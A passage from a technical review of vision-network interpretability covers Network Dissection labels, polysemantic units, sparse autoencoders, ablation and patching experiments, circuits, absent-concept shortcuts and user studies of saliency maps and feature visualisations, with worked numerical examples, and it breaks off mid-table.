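Across all 512 units in the last convolutional layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per formula to 0.099 with up to ten. Some of this rise is automatic, because the search has more formulas to choose from and keeps whichever scores best. Allowing longer formulas can therefore raise the score even when the extra concepts fit only by accident. The "bullring" formula also excludes railings, which may be an accident of this kind. A fairer test would score each formula on photographs that the search hadn't used.

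La Rosa and colleagues compared single labels with three-concept formulas on the same kind of network. With the formulas, the average IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of the highlighted area that the label covered rose only from 14% to 15%, so most of what strongly activates these units remains unexplained.

The search can also miss the best formula. If a unit responds only to blue cars, "blue" and "car" might both rank outside the ten best single concepts, and the program would then never try the combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that a beam search cannot show whether a better formula exists, and proposes a search that is guaranteed to find the best one. Even that formula can only use concepts in the dataset.

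### Units that respond to unrelated things

Formulas also help to distinguish a unit with a broad concept from a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things. Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and sorted them by hand:

| What the formula describes | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related things | 50 | Different kinds of tower |
| Things that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | "Cradle or autobus or fire escape" |
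| A concept with an exception | 10 | "(Water or river) and not blue" |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 | Ice and igloos, but also clean rooms |

The 40 units in the last row are 31% of the sample, but this figure is uncertain because the images for some of these units may share a feature that nobody noticed. Such a feature can be easy to miss, as in the second row, where cradles, buses and fire escapes all have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.

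Mu and Andreas looked only at the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues used an algorithm that groups similar values to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for a separate three-concept formula for each range. For one unit, the formulas described streets in increasingly specific settings as activation rose. For another, they described windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

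They found that about 85% of units were polysemantic over the full range, though they describe this judgement as subjective. Part of the increase from 31% comes from using a stricter test, since the labels for all five ranges now have to be related. If each range separately had a 31% chance of containing unrelated things, 84% of units would have unrelated things in at least one range. The ranges aren't independent, so this comparison is rough, but the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

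The lowest activations often had no specific meaning:

| Range of activation | Share of units with no specialised response | Average IoU | Predictions changed by removing the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.27 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 | 12.9% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.09 | 13.8% |

(The first two columns of results come from different samples of units in the same kind of network.)

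Labels in the lowest range were mostly combinations such as "black or blue or grey". La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of label in every range of an untrained network, so they regard these as default labels that the search produces when activations are random. The lowest range still has by far the highest IoU, because large highlights overlap easily with large concepts. A high IoU alone is therefore not evidence of a meaningful response, and has to be compared with the score an untrained unit would get.

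Dissection labels a unit using only its top 0.5% of activations, which leaves out other activations that affect the network's predictions. The last column shows that removing the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions, and that removing the second-lowest range changed just as many. The lower ranges probably contain many more values, so each one may matter less.

### Concepts spread over several units

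Even a perfect description of each unit could miss a concept that no single unit represents. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, Bau and colleagues found that the activation of one "window" unit predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture will have a large window. But large windows often appear when the unit is inactive, and they suggest that other units can produce these windows too.

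"Net2Vec" tested this idea on image classifiers by using a learned weighted sum of the units' thresholded activation maps to predict where a concept is. In most cases, a concept needed several units, and one unit often helped with several concepts.

Suppose dogs cover 100 pixels. One unit highlights 40 pixels on the dogs' heads and 10 outside the dogs. A second unit highlights 40 pixels on the dogs' bodies and a different 10 outside the dogs. Each unit has an IoU of 40/110 = 0.36 with "dog", while the two together have an IoU of 80/120 = 0.67. Network Dissection would report two mediocre dog units, but not how well the layer as a whole locates dogs.

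However, a program that fits hundreds of weights to a concept may find information that the network never uses. Mu and Andreas give this as one reason for studying single units, although they acknowledge that their method can't find concepts spread over several units.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

If a layer represents more features than it has units, as "Toy Models of Superposition" suggests, their directions have to overlap, which would explain polysemantic units. This works when few features are present at once. With two units, for example, a layer could represent three features:

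| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0 | 1 |
| Window | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Unit 1 responds to beds and windows, and unit 2 to lamps and windows. Any single-word label for either unit is incomplete.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It is a small second network that takes the layer's activations $a$ at one position and turns them into a longer list $z$, most of whose values are zero. It then reconstructs the activations from that list. In a common version, training minimises

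$$\lVert a - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|, \qquad z_j \ge 0$$

Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises many or large feature values.

Suppose the activations are 0.7 and 0.7. The autoencoder can reconstruct them with a window feature of value 1, or with a bed feature and a lamp feature of value 0.7 each, which add up to 1.4. The penalty favours the window because its total is lower, and this is correct if the photograph shows a window there.

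Researchers first used sparse autoencoders widely on language models, and by 2025 they were also applying them to vision models such as CLIP. Instead of labeling a network's units, they can use these autoencoders to search for a larger set of directions, called features, and label those. A feature from a convolutional layer has a value at every position, just as a unit does, so a program can threshold its map and compare it with outlines of beds or lamps.

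The tests in this section also apply to such features. A feature for a rare object needs extremely high specificity for most of its detections to be correct, and its label can still depend on the threshold and the dataset. The autoencoder also adds errors. If a bed and a lamp both lie within the receptive field of one position, the activations may be 1 and 1. The correct feature values add up to 2, but a window feature with a value of 1.43 gives almost the same activations at a lower penalty. The autoencoder would then activate the window feature where there is only a bed and a lamp.

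## Do the highlighted units show why the network made its prediction?

A unit can have an accurate concept label and still contribute nothing to the predicted class. An explanation of a prediction therefore has to connect the unit to the class score. This is easy if the score is a weighted sum of the units' total activations. In other networks, researchers remove units and measure what changes.

### Ranking units by their contribution

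In the extended account of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues explained single predictions with the ranking used earlier for the window and pillow units. They ran photographs through a ResNet-152 trained on scenes, then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) to recognise human actions, such as fishing, from the total activation $x_n$ of each unit in the last convolutional layer. The SVM scores each class with a weighted sum of these totals. For the highest-scoring class, they ranked the units by weight times activation, $w_n x_n$, and highlighted where the top units were most active.

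For a photograph classified as "gardening", the top units had the concept labels "person", "arm", "plate" and "potted plant". For "fishing", the labels were "person", "tree", "river" and "water".

In a linear classifier, setting a unit's total to zero would lower the score by exactly $w_n x_n$, so the ranking correctly identifies the units that raised the score most. However, the ranking explains the SVM's prediction. The ResNet learned to predict scenes, and "gardening" isn't one of its classes.

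A highly ranked unit can also have a label that doesn't match what it responded to. The "plate" unit raised the score for "gardening", but it may have responded to something other than a plate. In another photograph of gardening, the SVM wrongly predicted "cutting vegetables", and the second-ranked unit was labeled "table" but highlighted the ground. Zhou and colleagues blame the error on this unit. That is plausible, but the ranking doesn't show that the prediction would have been right without it. Setting the unit's total to zero and recomputing all the scores would show whether the prediction changes to "gardening".

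### What the ranking leaves out

A prediction depends on which class scores highest, so a unit that raises two scores equally doesn't help to decide between them. Suppose the contributions for one photograph are:

| Unit | "Gardening" | "Cutting vegetables" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Potted plant | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Table | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| The other 2,045 units together | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
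| Total | 8.5 | 7.5 | 1 |

A list of the largest contributions to "gardening" would start with "person", which doesn't affect the choice between these two actions. It would omit "table", whose contribution is negative. The contributions of the potted plant and the table cancel out, so the winning margin of 1 comes from the other 2,045 units, which nobody would look at individually.

Ranking the differences in the last column would solve part of this problem. It can show that the "table" unit favoured "cutting vegetables", but it would not explain what happens in earlier layers, such as why the unit responded to the ground.

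The ranking also omits interactions in earlier layers, which combine their inputs through ReLUs. The units don't interact in the last step because it is a plain sum. The ranking doesn't work for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, because these networks have no single weight $w_n$ for each unit.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues used ablation to study the VGG-16 scene classifier with the airplane unit. They chose units from the 512 in its last convolutional layer and forced them to output zero, without retraining the network or changing anything else.

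For each scene class, the researchers measured how accurately the network told it from all the others, on a balanced test where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They used training photographs to rank the units by how much accuracy fell when each was removed alone. They ran the final test on new photographs, so units that had seemed important only by chance wouldn't have inflated the result.

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Average over 365 classes | Overall accuracy with 365 choices |
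|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | not given | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for the class | 64.0% | not given | not given |
| The 20 most important for the class | 53.5% | 53.0% | 52.6% (for "ski resort") |
| The 492 least important for the class | 77.7% | 3.6 points below the full network | 2.1% (for "ski resort") |

Removing four units, less than 1% of the layer, eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over guessing for ski resorts. Removing 20 eliminated nearly all of it but hardly affected the other classes. Keeping only those 20 preserved most of the accuracy for ski resorts, but the network then failed on nearly all other classes.

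The top four units were labeled snow, mountains, houses and trees, which all make sense for a ski resort. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes tended to match their concepts better than units important to one class or none. They conclude that the network recognizes a scene by solving simpler problems, such as finding snow and trees.

The numbers are strong evidence that the network relies mostly on a few units to recognize each class. But Bau and colleagues chose those units by how much accuracy fell when they were removed, not by their labels, so the result would have been the same if the four units had been labelled "curtain", "dog", "purple" and "sink".

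In another experiment, on a network that generates pictures of churches, they did choose units by label. They removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree", and the area covered by trees in 10,000 generated pictures fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. The label predicted the effect, so this is a better test of the label than the ski resort experiment. This test is possible only because a generator's output contains trees, whereas a classifier outputs only scores.

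### Do selective units matter?

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) questioned whether units that respond mainly to one class are worth studying. They scored each unit's class selectivity by comparing its average activation for the class that activated it most with its average for all other classes. They then removed units one at a time and checked whether removing the more selective ones harmed the network's performance more.

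Morcos and colleagues found that removing more selective units did not generally do more damage to a network's performance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. The results for a ResNet trained on ImageNet were similar. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units, including activation maximisation, might be misleading.

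Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. When they removed a conv5 unit, which responded to beds, from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 points for "bedroom". With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point fall in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or 0.06 points, so a unit can be vital to one class and barely affect the average.

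Removing other units had effects like those of removing the bed unit. Without a unit that responded to waterfalls, accuracy for "waterfall" fell by 50 points, and for more than half of the units in conv5, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the largest of 365 changes is bound to turn up some large drops, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units for comparison. Removing these mixtures lowered accuracy for the worst-affected class by less than removing single units did.

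Both studies found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. In the reply, however, removing more selective units caused a larger drop in accuracy for the class most affected. A close match between a unit and a concept also predicted this drop, though less strongly.

In the reply, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the concepts a unit highlights predict its role. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets to predict, from a unit's IoU with every concept, which class is most affected when that unit is removed. On two other AlexNets, the classifier was right for 38.67% of the units, far better than chance with 365 possible classes. What a unit highlights is therefore informative about its role, but guesses based on it about the most affected class would still usually be wrong.

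### Networks trained to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that ablation can't settle the matter. It damages a network that learned to work with the unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn a selective unit at all. They changed the training instead, adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} - \alpha \, \mu_{SI}$$

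Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity, and a positive one encourages it.

For a ResNet-18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, setting $\alpha$ to −1 lowered the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Even with selectivity down to 0.12, accuracy was no worse than normal. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength Leavitt and Morcos tried, eventually to about 25%. Selectivity might have moved from single units into mixtures of units, so they also searched each layer for the most selective weighted sum of its units, and found that the selectivity of this sum fell too.

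*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from these results that the selectivity of single units may be a "red herring" for understanding networks. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class-selective units are important for learning in the first few passes through the training images.

The main difficulty in applying this dispute to Network Dissection is that class selectivity doesn't measure how well a unit matches a concept. Suppose a unit in a scene classifier detects trees perfectly, averaging 10 on the 183 scene classes that contain trees and 0 on the other 182. Its average outside any one tree class is 5, so its selectivity is (10 − 5)/(10 + 5) = 0.33. A unit that responds only to ski resorts scores 1. Penalising class selectivity would therefore discourage the ski resort unit much more than the tree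 unit. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they had measured selectivity for classes but not for features.

Leavitt and Morcos show that a network can do well with less selective units, but this also doesn't settle whether the highlighted units show why a network made its prediction. An ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, and an explanation of its prediction has to describe what it uses.

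### What ablation can't settle

Ablation can be misleading even as a measure of what a trained network uses, partly because units can be redundant. Suppose a network predicts "bedroom" when the activations of two bed units add up to more than 5, and each unit has an activation of 6. Removing either unit leaves the prediction unchanged because the other is enough, but removing both changes it. Someone who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that beds don't matter.

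Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found this kind of effect in a small network for handwritten digits. Removing two units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy for the digit 5 by 5.7 points, so a unit that helps the network recognize one class can make it worse at recognizing another.

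The result also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues compared setting units to zero with setting them to their average activation, and found that zero did significantly less damage. Neither value is obviously right. Setting a snow unit to zero can signal to later layers that there is no snow, while setting it to its average can signal that there is some snow everywhere, which may never occur in a real photograph.

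Class accuracy is also an average over many photographs. The "house" unit may be important for recognizing ski resorts in general but irrelevant to a photograph of an empty slope. Explaining one prediction requires removing the unit while the network processes that photograph and seeing how the network's scores change.

The most serious problem for a concept label is that ablating a unit removes its response to everything, including things the label doesn't mention. Suppose a unit labelled "snow" has an activation of 10 on a photograph of a ski resort, with 6 coming from the snow and 4 from the blue sky above it. If the unit's weight for "ski resort" is 1, ablating it lowers that score by 10, but only 6 of the drop is due to the snow. On a photograph with more sky and less snow, most of the unit's effect could come from the sky.

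This is plausible, because little of the highlighted area lay on the labelled concept in the study by La Rosa and colleagues.

Bau and colleagues show how the unit labels can mislead. They altered a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, sofas and people's heads, in places where the photograph had no such objects. A list of the most active units important to "bedroom" could therefore include "bed" and "sofa". Those units did help cause the prediction, but someone who hadn't seen the photograph would wrongly assume that it showed a bed and a sofa.

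### Testing the concept as well as the unit

The label "snow" explains the prediction only if the snow activates the unit and the unit raises the class score. Ablation tests only whether the unit affects the score. Researchers can test whether snow affects the unit by changing the snow in the photograph.

Zaigrajew and colleagues built such a test for the labels generated by their program LINE. They use an image-editing model to remove the labelled concept from a photograph, then measure how far the unit's activation falls. This is a better check than finding more photographs of the concept, because the rest of the scene stays roughly the same. If the "snow" unit stays just as active after the snow is removed, the label is wrong or incomplete. But the test doesn't measure the effect on the predicted class, so it can't explain a prediction by itself.

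*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) uses text instructions to an image-editing model to change a property of the photograph in small steps, and measures how the network's prediction responds. This works for any classifier because it doesn't examine the network's internals, but for the same reason it can't show which units caused the prediction to change.

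Combining the two kinds of test would cover the whole path. Let $x$ be the original photograph, $x'$ the same photograph without snow, and $S$ the score for "ski resort". Run the network on $x'$, but replace the activations $a_k$ of the "snow" unit with the ones it had on $x$. The share of the snow's effect that this restores is

$$\frac{S\big(x';\, a_k \leftarrow a_k(x)\big) - S(x')}{S(x) - S(x')}$$

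Suppose the score is 10 with the snow and 4 without it, and restoring the unit raises the score to 8. Restoring the unit then recovers 4 of the 6 points lost by removing the snow, or two thirds. If restoring the unit made no difference, the unit might still matter for ski resorts, but not because of the snow in this photograph. The shares of different units needn't add up to 1, because later layers can combine the units' outputs in complicated ways.

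Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a network into another. Researchers increasingly use interventions like this on vision models, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026). One recent method inserts the activations for a patch of a photograph into a neutral image to measure what that patch contributes. *Inference Dynamics* compares matched pairs of images and intervenes at each layer separately. According to its subtitle, image classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", which suggests that a test's result can depend on the layer at which the evidence is removed.

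All of these tests depend on the edit. An image-editing model that removes snow may also change the light, the shadows or the colour of the sky, any of which could affect the unit. People can reject obviously bad edits but may not notice small changes that matter to the network. Patching has a similar weakness because it can give the later layers a combination of activations that no real photograph would produce.

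### Tracing a unit's inputs and outputs

Another approach is to read the weights that connect the units. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compared a network to computer code with lines such as "is_wheel = ???" and "is_car = ???". Concept labels supply the names on the left, but the computation on the right has to come from the weights. Olah argued that we can understand the weights only once we understand the units, so labelling units correctly is a necessary first step.

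*Zoom In* describes several of these circuits, which are groups of units and the weights between them. In one, units that detect eyes, snout, fur and tongue feed into a unit that detects a dog's head, and in another, wheel and window detectors feed into a car detector. Such a circuit is much better evidence for labeling a unit "car" than a set of highlighted cars, because it shows which features the unit's response depends on.

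It can also reveal interactions that a ranking misses. Suppose a car unit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{wheel} + \text{window} - 5)$$

If both inputs are 4, the car unit has an activation of 3. Without the wheel or without the window, its activation is 0. Ablation would therefore attribute 3 to each input, for a total of 6, twice the actual activation. The unit needs both inputs, and no list of separate contributions can express that.

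The most demanding test of an explanation of a circuit is to rebuild the circuit from it. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used the weights of InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, to work out how its units detect curves. The researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, based on that explanation. The handmade units responded much like the originals to artificial curves of various sizes and orientations. If the explanation had been badly wrong, their responses would probably have differed more.

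The rebuilt circuit explains how some units come to respond to curves, but not why the network classifies a particular photograph as a bedroom. A full explanation would have to trace the computation from the pixels through every important unit to the class score. That takes a lot of work, especially when units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have started to automate part of it. For example, *Inference Dynamics* mentions Vi-CD, a method that extracts circuits from vision transformers connection by connection.

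### A shortcut with nothing to highlight

Highlights can show only what is in the photograph, but a prediction can also depend on something that is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit can combine a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept with a positive input from something else. For example, a network might recognise an Irish setter partly because the photograph doesn't show the snout of a different breed.

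To demonstrate the problem, they built a small network by hand that distinguishes rightward motion from motion in both directions. One output subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, and the other averages the two. If each kind of motion has a value of 1 when present, the outputs are:

| Motion in the images | Output for "rightward only" | Output for "both directions" |
|---|---|---|
| Rightward | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
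| Both | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |

When the network predicts "rightward only", standard attribution and the most strongly activating patches both point to the rightward motion. But that motion is present whether or not there is also leftward motion. The network makes this prediction because there is no leftward motion, which neither method shows.

The same thing can hide a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answers on the training images for the wrong reason. Suppose all the training photographs of hotel rooms come from a website that adds a watermark, and none of the bedrooms have one. A network with one unit for beds and one for watermarks could learn these scores:

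$$S_{\text{bedroom}} = 1.2 \times \text{bed} - \text{watermark}, \qquad S_{\text{hotel}} = \text{bed}$$

A bed gives the bed unit a total of 10, and a watermark gives the other unit a total of 5.

| Photograph | "Bedroom" score | "Hotel room" score | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, no watermark | 12 | 10 | Bedroom |
| Bed and watermark | 7 | 10 | Hotel room |

The network tells bedrooms from hotel rooms only by the watermark, so it would give the same answer for any bedroom or hotel room without one. For a bedroom without a watermark, the explanation would be a unit labelled "bed" with a highlight on the bed. That explanation leaves out the watermark, even though the label is correct, the highlight is accurate, and the unit supplies the whole score.

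Ablating the watermark unit wouldn't reveal the shortcut on this photograph either, because the unit's activation is already zero. Ablation would reveal the shortcut only on photographs of hotel rooms, where removing the unit changes the prediction to "bedroom".

Hesse and colleagues propose examining such photographs by computing the attribution for one class on images from other classes. In a photograph of a hotel room with a watermark, the watermark contributes −5 to "bedroom", which reveals the shortcut. They also search for images that minimise a unit's activation, which show what suppresses it. They use the activation before the ReLU because afterwards a suppressed unit looks the same as one that detected nothing.

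They report that networks trained on ImageNet use absent concepts, and that accounting for them improved attempts to remove a network's biases. A negative value isn't proof, because attribution maps can be noisy. Someone checking for the watermark shortcut still has to include photographs with watermarks, which is difficult if nobody suspects that watermarks matter.

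## Do the pictures help people predict what the network will do?

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do with a photograph they haven't seen. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by showing people the pictures and counting how many of their predictions are right. A high score doesn't prove that the pictures are faithful to the network, but if people still have to guess, the pictures haven't helped them understand it much.

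### Learning a classifier's habits from saliency maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such a test with 1,150 online participants and six kinds of saliency map. Participants saw five photographs, each with the network's prediction and a map, then predicted the network's answers for seven new photographs without maps. They did this three times, learning from 15 photographs in all. A baseline group learned without maps. To account for the possibility that any map would make people pay more attention, a control group got maps of what catches the human eye, which don't depend on the network.

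There were three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf.** The network had learned to decide by the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Two families of leaves.** Shape alone doesn't separate these leaves, so people had to notice details such as veins.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** The network was an ordinary ImageNet classifier that often confuses the two.

In both animal tasks, the network was wrong about half of the photographs shown, so knowing the animals didn't help. The score for each kind of map is

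$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who learned with the maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who learned without maps}}$$

For example, after the last round of the husky task, people who had learned from Grad-CAM maps got 84.1% right, compared with 62.9% for the baseline group, a ratio of 1.34. These are the scores over all three rounds:

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
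| Control, unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient map of several noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly in the husky task, and gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did in the leaf task. No map helped in the fox task. The difference between the husky and leaf results probably comes from resolution, since a coarse map can show that the network uses the snow but not which leaf veins it uses.

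Ribeiro and colleagues had introduced the husky task and also found that explanations exposed the bias. But they asked whether people trusted the network, which doesn't show whether people could predict its answers.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which regions matter to the network but not which features of those regions matter. A map can mark a fox's ears without showing whether their shape, size or colour matters. As evidence, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes. But with only three tasks, some other difference between the fox task and the other two could explain the pattern. For example, an ImageNet classifier may use more complicated rules than a network that detects snow.

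In the same study, maps that did well in deletion tests were not more useful to people. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative. This could be because deletion tests are a poor measure of faithfulness, or because a faithful map can still be hard to read.

Other user studies have had mixed results too. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies of explanations for images, text and tables, and found slightly more positive results than inconclusive or negative ones.

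### Choosing the photograph that activates a unit

Pictures that activate a unit might supply the missing information about what it detects. Borowski and colleagues compared two kinds of picture for units in GoogLeNet, the photographs that activate a unit most strongly and synthetic images made by activation maximisation. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

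The ten participants scored 82% with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without any example images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and 3.7 seconds faster on average when they answered correctly. In a second experiment, 23 participants scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than others. Units that researchers had picked out as easy to interpret weren't significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

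Synthetic images are supposed to isolate the feature that causes the response. If a unit responds to feathers, its strongest photographs probably show birds, and you can't tell from them whether the feathers, the beak or the sky matters. People don't need to know this to do the task, because someone who thinks the unit responds to beaks will still correctly choose the photograph of a bird. The 92% therefore shows that people can recognise the kind of photograph a unit responds to, but it doesn't show that they know which part causes the response.

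The new photographs also came from the extremes, one activating the unit very strongly and the other very weakly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task online with 767 units from nine networks, seven of them convolutional. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% for every network, and no newer network did better than GoogLeNet.

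They then made the task harder for two of the networks by choosing the new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations and the matching low percentile. Even at the 99th percentile, about 12,800 of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. It kept falling as the new photographs' activations became less extreme. People can use a unit's top images to recognise other top images, but they learn much less from them about how the unit responds to everything else.

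### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

Asking people what would change a unit's response is a better test of whether they know its cause. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that would activate the unit more. For a unit that responds to feathers, a square over the beak should lower the activation less than one over the wing.

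Fifty online workers took part in each condition:

| Example images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |

The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers, so carelessness can't explain the workers' low scores.

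The partly blurred photographs kept only the patch that affected the unit most in focus. They are the closest thing in the experiment to a dissection highlight, though the researchers found the patch by covering parts of the photograph instead of thresholding an activation map. Showing people this patch didn't help them more than showing them whole photographs.

The 60% without examples suggests that people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would score 63%, and so would always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer patch. If people either know an answer or guess, and $k$ is the share of answers they know, then

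$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \quad k = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

If people guess between two options whenever they don't know the answer, an accuracy of 60% means they knew 20% of the answers, and 67% means they knew 34%. The difference means the example images supplied the answer in only about one trial in seven.

The test may understate what people know, because a large square can't cover exactly the feature that drives a unit. People tended to do better when the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the unit.

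### Right answers by elimination

Participants could choose correctly between the two photographs without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if the photographs that activate a unit weakly all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the answer must be the other one.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They repeated the task with two networks from the 2023 study, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking (number 25,000 of 50,000), which give almost no clue to what the unit responds to. Without a shortcut, people should have scored 50%.

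| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |

Both networks were above 50%, so the 2023 scores probably include some answers by elimination. The two scores also can't be compared directly, because the shortcut helped more with ResNet-50. ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 above its baseline, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses.

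That conclusion depends on subtracting the baselines. As a share of the points available above its baseline, ResNet-50 gained 57.5% (23 of 40) and ViT-B/32 gained 56.9% (26.4 of 46.4), which is practically equal. It is safer to conclude that the experiment doesn't show which network has more interpretable units.

The inflation from elimination is also probably smaller than the ten points by which ResNet-50's baseline exceeds 50%, because people would have known the answer anyway in many trials where elimination works. If knowing the answer and being able to find it by elimination are independent, the scores without elimination would be about 79% for ResNet-50 and 78% for ViT-B/32.

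Elimination probably raised the scores in the 2020 experiments too, since participants there also saw weakly activating images. But it can't explain why participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images. In one condition, Borowski and colleagues showed only a single strongly activating image, and participants still scored 73% with photographs and about 65% with synthetic images. Elimination doesn't affect the test with covered patches, because its example images were all strongly activating.

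Corn activates the unit weakly, so people who eliminate the corn are using a real fact about the unit. But they can't tell from this fact what to call the unit.

### Pointing and naming

The 2026 study replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the response occurred in each photograph. In one task, they clicked where they expected a response in a new photograph. In the other, they wrote a short description of what causes the response and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

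All six networks were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a list of values for each patch. Colin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features instead of single units. They chose the features that mattered most when a simple classifier on top of the network assigned ImageNet classes.

To score a click, let $p$ be the share of pixels in the new photograph's heatmap that are less active than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share that are less active than the average. The score is

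$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 80% of a heatmap's pixels are less active than the average. A click on a pixel more active than 90% of the others scores 0.75, and one on a pixel more active than 40% scores 0.25. A pixel of average activity scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. But random clicks on this heatmap would average 0.35, so the score for random clicking still varies between features.

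Descriptions got two scores. The plausibility score, for which chance level is 0.19, used CLIP to compare each description with crops from the nine photographs. The agreement score used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Network | Training data | Clicks (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
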